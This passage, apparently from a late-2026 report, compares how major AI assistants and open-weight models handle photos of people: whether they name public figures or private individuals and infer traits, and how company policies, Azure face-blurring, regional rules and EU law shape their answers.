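Only Gemini named all seven public figures. With so few faces, its true error rate could still be as high as about 35%, at 95% confidence, even if the faces were independent tests. Woolf tried Gemini on more pictures and roughly estimated that it was right over 90% of the time, but he couldn't publish those pictures, so the estimate is hard to check.

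The poster is also weaker evidence of face recognition than it seems. It came out in April 2025, after Gemini's training data ended, so Gemini can't have learned the answer from a caption to that poster. But the studio had announced the cast a year earlier, so a model that recognised the film could have recalled the actors from news stories. Llama and Mistral seem to have recognised the film but recalled the wrong cast, since most of the actors they named had appeared in earlier Fantastic Four films.

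Mistral's mistake about Chan may have a similar cause. The model identified her as Sheryl Sandberg, a former Meta executive who looks nothing like Chan but appears in many photographs with Zuckerberg. It may have recognised him and named someone often pictured with him. A model could misidentify a private person standing next to someone famous in the same way.

None of the models named Woolf, but this does not show that they protect private people, because a model that doesn't recognize a face can give the same reply as one that follows a rule against naming the person. Mistral's reply was false, since the same model had named Obama.

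Further tests by Woolf showed that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 could recognize the famous faces they had declined to name. Newer models have since superseded all six, and Anthropic no longer lists Sonnet 4 among the Claude models that accept images.

### What the products do in late 2026

The table below combines the companies' documents with the most recent tests. A year in brackets marks an answer based on evidence from before 2026. "Unknown" means that neither a company document nor a good test provides a clear answer.

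| Product | Accepts images with people | Describes them | Names public figures | Names private people | Infers traits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes (2025) | Unknown; refused in 2025 | Unknown; refused in 2025 | Unknown |
| Claude | Yes | Yes (2025) | No, by policy | No, by policy | Unknown |
| Gemini | Yes | Yes (2025) | Yes, celebrities | Not an intended use | Unknown |
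| Copilot | Yes, but users need the people's consent | Yes, at least a user's selfie | Unknown; users may not ask | Unknown; users may not ask | Unknown; users may not ask about some traits |
| Meta AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Grok | Probably (2025) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon Nova | Yes | Unknown | No, by policy | No, by policy | Unknown |
| Open-weight models | Yes | Yes (2025) | Some do (2025) | Unknown | Unknown |

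The last column is almost empty because companies publish much less about inferring people's traits than about identifying them. In 2023 OpenAI reported how often GPT-4V refused both kinds of question, but current developer documentation mostly covers only identification.

The most surprising gap is that OpenAI does not tell users whether ChatGPT will identify people in their photographs. It does state that every ChatGPT model accepts images, on free and paid plans, and that people using the mobile website can attach a photograph before they sign in.

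Google's rule is now almost the opposite of the one it had for Bard. A July 2026 copy of *Image understanding*, a Google Cloud guide for developers, states that the company's models "aren't meant to be used to identify people who aren't celebrities". The guide also states that the models refuse to answer questions about images that violate Google's safety policies, but it doesn't promise that they will refuse to identify private people. It also doesn't define a celebrity, so a developer can't tell whether the rule allows Gemini to name a town councillor or someone whose video spread last week.

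Google's search tools don't all behave like Gemini. A journalist looked up stills from apparent deepfakes of real people for Indicator's *How good are generalist AI tools at identifying public figures in videos*, published in August 2025. Google Lens often replied "Results for people are limited". AI Mode, a chat feature in Google Search, was more willing to answer but mistook the television presenter Jorge Ramos for Anderson Cooper. If the videos were deepfakes, that may have made the faces harder to recognise.

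Amazon makes no exception for celebrities in Nova, its family of models for developers. According to AWS's *Image understanding limitations*, the models do not identify or name individuals in images, documents or videos and will refuse to do so. Read literally, this would stop Nova from repeating a name printed under a photograph in a scanned newspaper. Amazon does sell a separate celebrity recognition service, which the GETReason researchers used to add names to their prompts.

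Microsoft's (2025) terms of use for Copilot, which took effect in October 2025, prohibit users from using it to identify people by their faces, verify someone's identity, or infer sensitive information such as race or religion. The terms don't show how Copilot responds when someone asks it to do these things anyway.

The terms also forbid users to share images that include other people without their consent. Taken literally, this rules out the family photograph at the monument, because strangers are in the background. Microsoft doesn't appear to enforce the rule that strictly. In an account of how Copilot works, Microsoft (2026) describes classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content and a scan for images of child sexual abuse, but no check for bystanders. In practice, it is up to the user to get the strangers' consent.

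Copilot may also ask users for permission to process biometric data such as faces and hands. In its privacy FAQ, Microsoft gives the example of someone who takes a selfie and asks for help choosing a hairstyle, for which Copilot may analyse their facial features. Users consent once, and that consent covers every Copilot feature that takes images or video. This works for a selfie, but when the user shares a photograph of someone else, the person whose face Copilot analyses is not the one who consented.

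Much less is known about Meta AI and Grok. Meta's plans for NameTag were for its glasses, and Woolf's result came from Llama 4 Scout, a model that anyone can download, so neither shows how Meta AI answers a user who uploads a photograph. Grok accepted news photographs in a Tow Center test reported by Columbia Journalism Review, but the researchers asked where and when photojournalists had taken the pictures, not who was in them.

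Companies that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, have less control over how people use them. Whoever runs a copy decides whether to add an upload filter or a system prompt. Only the effects of training come with the download, and these vary between models. Qwen3-VL hardly ever refused in the MultiPriv tests, but InternVL2.5-78B gave some evasive answers in the MMPB tests, and Mistral Small 3.2 refused one picture in Woolf's test. It is unknown whether Mistral's newer models name people.

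### From blocked pictures to named celebrities

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Google's Bard deletes pictures of people, and Microsoft's Bing Chat blurs faces |
| September 2023 | OpenAI reports that GPT-4V accepts pictures of people but refuses questions about identity and traits |
| May 2024 | Microsoft bans face recognition by or for US police departments on its Azure OpenAI service |
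| August 2024 | Anthropic publishes a prompt, dated July, that tells Claude to respond as if it were face blind |
| November 2024 | A Copilot user reports that the product still blurs faces |
| By February 2025 | Anthropic has removed the "face blind" instruction |
| May 2025 | Azure still blurs faces, while OpenAI's own service shows them to the same models |
| July 2025 | Gemini names public figures in Woolf's test, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 decline |
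| October 2025 | Copilot terms that forbid facial identification take effect |
| July 2026 | Google's guide for developers excludes only people who aren't celebrities |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's guide for developers still excludes everyone |

The companies have moved in the same direction on accepting photographs, but not on naming people. Google at first deleted a picture of a prime minister, but later named the prime minister. Anthropic stopped having Claude pretend it can't recognise faces, but kept the rule against naming people from their faces.

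Microsoft kept blurring faces much longer than Google kept blocking photographs. In *Microsoft copilot photo upload function* (2024), a post on Microsoft's support forum, a user complained that Copilot had covered the face in an uploaded photograph with a blurred square. This was 16 months after Microsoft announced image uploads for Bing Chat. By August 2026, Microsoft's privacy FAQ mentioned blurred faces only when discussing training data, from which the company removes identifying details. The FAQ also included an example about hairstyles that would make little sense if Copilot still blurred selfies. Microsoft therefore probably stopped blurring uploads between the 2024 post and August 2026, though it doesn't seem to have announced the change.

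Microsoft's written rules on traits changed as well. The November 2024 version of its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* forbade developers to infer a person's gender, race, specific age or emotional state from images, but allowed age range, hair colour and "mouth state". Read strictly, these rules let a developer's app report that the person at the monument was smiling and in their sixties, but not that the person was a woman, was 63 or was happy. The 2025 Copilot terms, which cover a different product, no longer list gender, age or emotion among their examples of sensitive information.

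The police rule shows that restrictions can also become tighter. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reports that earlier Azure terms prohibited all users from identifying people by their faces. The new version added a complete ban for US police. It also forbade police anywhere in the world from using real-time face recognition on mobile cameras, such as body-worn ones, to identify people in uncontrolled settings.

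### Who runs the product

The best evidence that the operator matters is a case where two companies ran the same models. Developers can use OpenAI's models through OpenAI's own service or through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. *Azure GPT endpoints with vision capabilities have faces in the image blurred* (De Angeli, 2025), a question posted on a Microsoft forum in May 2025, reported that a developer had sent a picture of a face to GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini through both services and asked about its expression. On Azure, both models described the person's posture instead and, when asked, replied that the face was blurry. Through OpenAI's service, they described the expression.

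A forum moderator, whom Microsoft labels as external staff, confirmed the cause. Azure blurred every face it detected before the model received the picture, and developers couldn't switch this off. Microsoft had already announced the blurring by the time it began to offer GPT-4 Turbo with Vision on Azure. The moderator's explanation and Microsoft's announcement both support the developer's report, which would be thin evidence on its own. The difference between the two services therefore came from Microsoft's software, not OpenAI's training.

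Refusal training stays with a model when another company hosts it. Developers can use Claude through Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic says that Claude refuses to name people in pictures, and it makes no exception for any of these platforms. A developer on Google's cloud can therefore send the same picture of Obama to Gemini and Claude, and get his name from Gemini but a refusal from Claude.

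In Copilot, Microsoft's software and the model's training can both affect the same answer. Microsoft uses its own models as well as models from OpenAI and other developers, and adds its own system message and classifiers to all of them. Its software routes each request to one of these models, so two users with the same photograph may get answers from different models. If Copilot declines to name someone, a user can't tell whether Microsoft's software or the model's training was responsible.

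### Apps, developer access and region

Companies often object when researchers test a model through developer access and draw conclusions about the app. When Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, tested how chatbots handled misinformation, OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect the typical consumer experience of ChatGPT. Google said much the same about Gemini and added that the models tested were out of date. The objection is reasonable because an app has its own system prompt and sometimes its own filters and tools.

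In Woolf's test, however, the companies' apps gave the same results as developer access through OpenRouter. When he uploaded the picture of Obama, ChatGPT and Claude declined to name him and Gemini named him, just as their models did through OpenRouter. This was only one picture, but it suggests that in mid-2025 these products differed mainly because of their models.

Developers can sometimes get permissions that ordinary users can't. Microsoft's July 2025 list of Azure's default safety filters includes one for "Identification of Individuals and Inference of Sensitive Attributes". It checks the developer's request, not the model's answer. Filters for hate and violence act once content reaches medium severity, but this one has no severity level, so it presumably either flags a request or lets it through. In its code of conduct from the same month, Microsoft forbids developers to identify people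 by their faces unless they have its approval for modified filtering or monitoring. Copilot's terms offer consumers no such approval.

Some products work differently by region. Be My Eyes stopped describing faces to users in Illinois, and Google doesn't offer Face Groups everywhere. Microsoft does not train its models on uploads from Copilot users in Brazil, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea, Vietnam or mainland China. It may train on a photograph uploaded in London, with bystanders' faces blurred. These training rules concern what happens to a picture after it is uploaded. It is unknown whether any of the large chat assistants will name a person in one country and refuse in another.

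Microsoft reserves the right to limit some Copilot features for users under 18 and for people who haven't signed in, but it doesn't specify in its terms whether those features include answering questions about photographs.

### What is known about the companies' motives

The wording of Microsoft's rules shows the influence of European law. Microsoft bars Copilot users from inferring sensitive information, and its list of examples, from race to sexual orientation, matches the one in the EU AI Act's ban on sorting people by biometric data, in the same order. Microsoft's code for developers also repeats, almost word for word, the Act's ban on building face databases through untargeted scraping.

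The Act doesn't forbid an assistant from telling a private user who is in a picture, so it doesn't explain Microsoft's ban on facial identification. The moderator who answered De Angeli attributed the blurring to privacy regulations and Microsoft's principles for responsible AI, without naming a particular law.

Law can't fully explain the differences between companies either. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all American companies that face the same Illinois statute and European regulations, yet in July 2025 only Google's model named Obama. Google had been sued in Illinois over face templates made from photographs, so it had as much reason as the others to fear such lawsuits. The companies may read the law differently or accept different amounts of risk, but they haven't published their reasoning.

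Woolf suspects that Gemini did best because Google, as a search company, has more training data. That might explain why Gemini got more names right than Llama or Mistral, but not why Google lets it name people. A more plausible guess is that Google already named celebrities in its search products and saw little extra harm in letting a chatbot do the same. ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4’s Facial Recognition Capabilities* reported in 2023 that Google let well-known people opt out of recognition by one of its tools, and that OpenAI was considering something similar. An opt-out would give celebrities some control without making the assistant refuse to name any of them. Neither Google's guide for developers nor OpenAI's help page mentions an opt-out.
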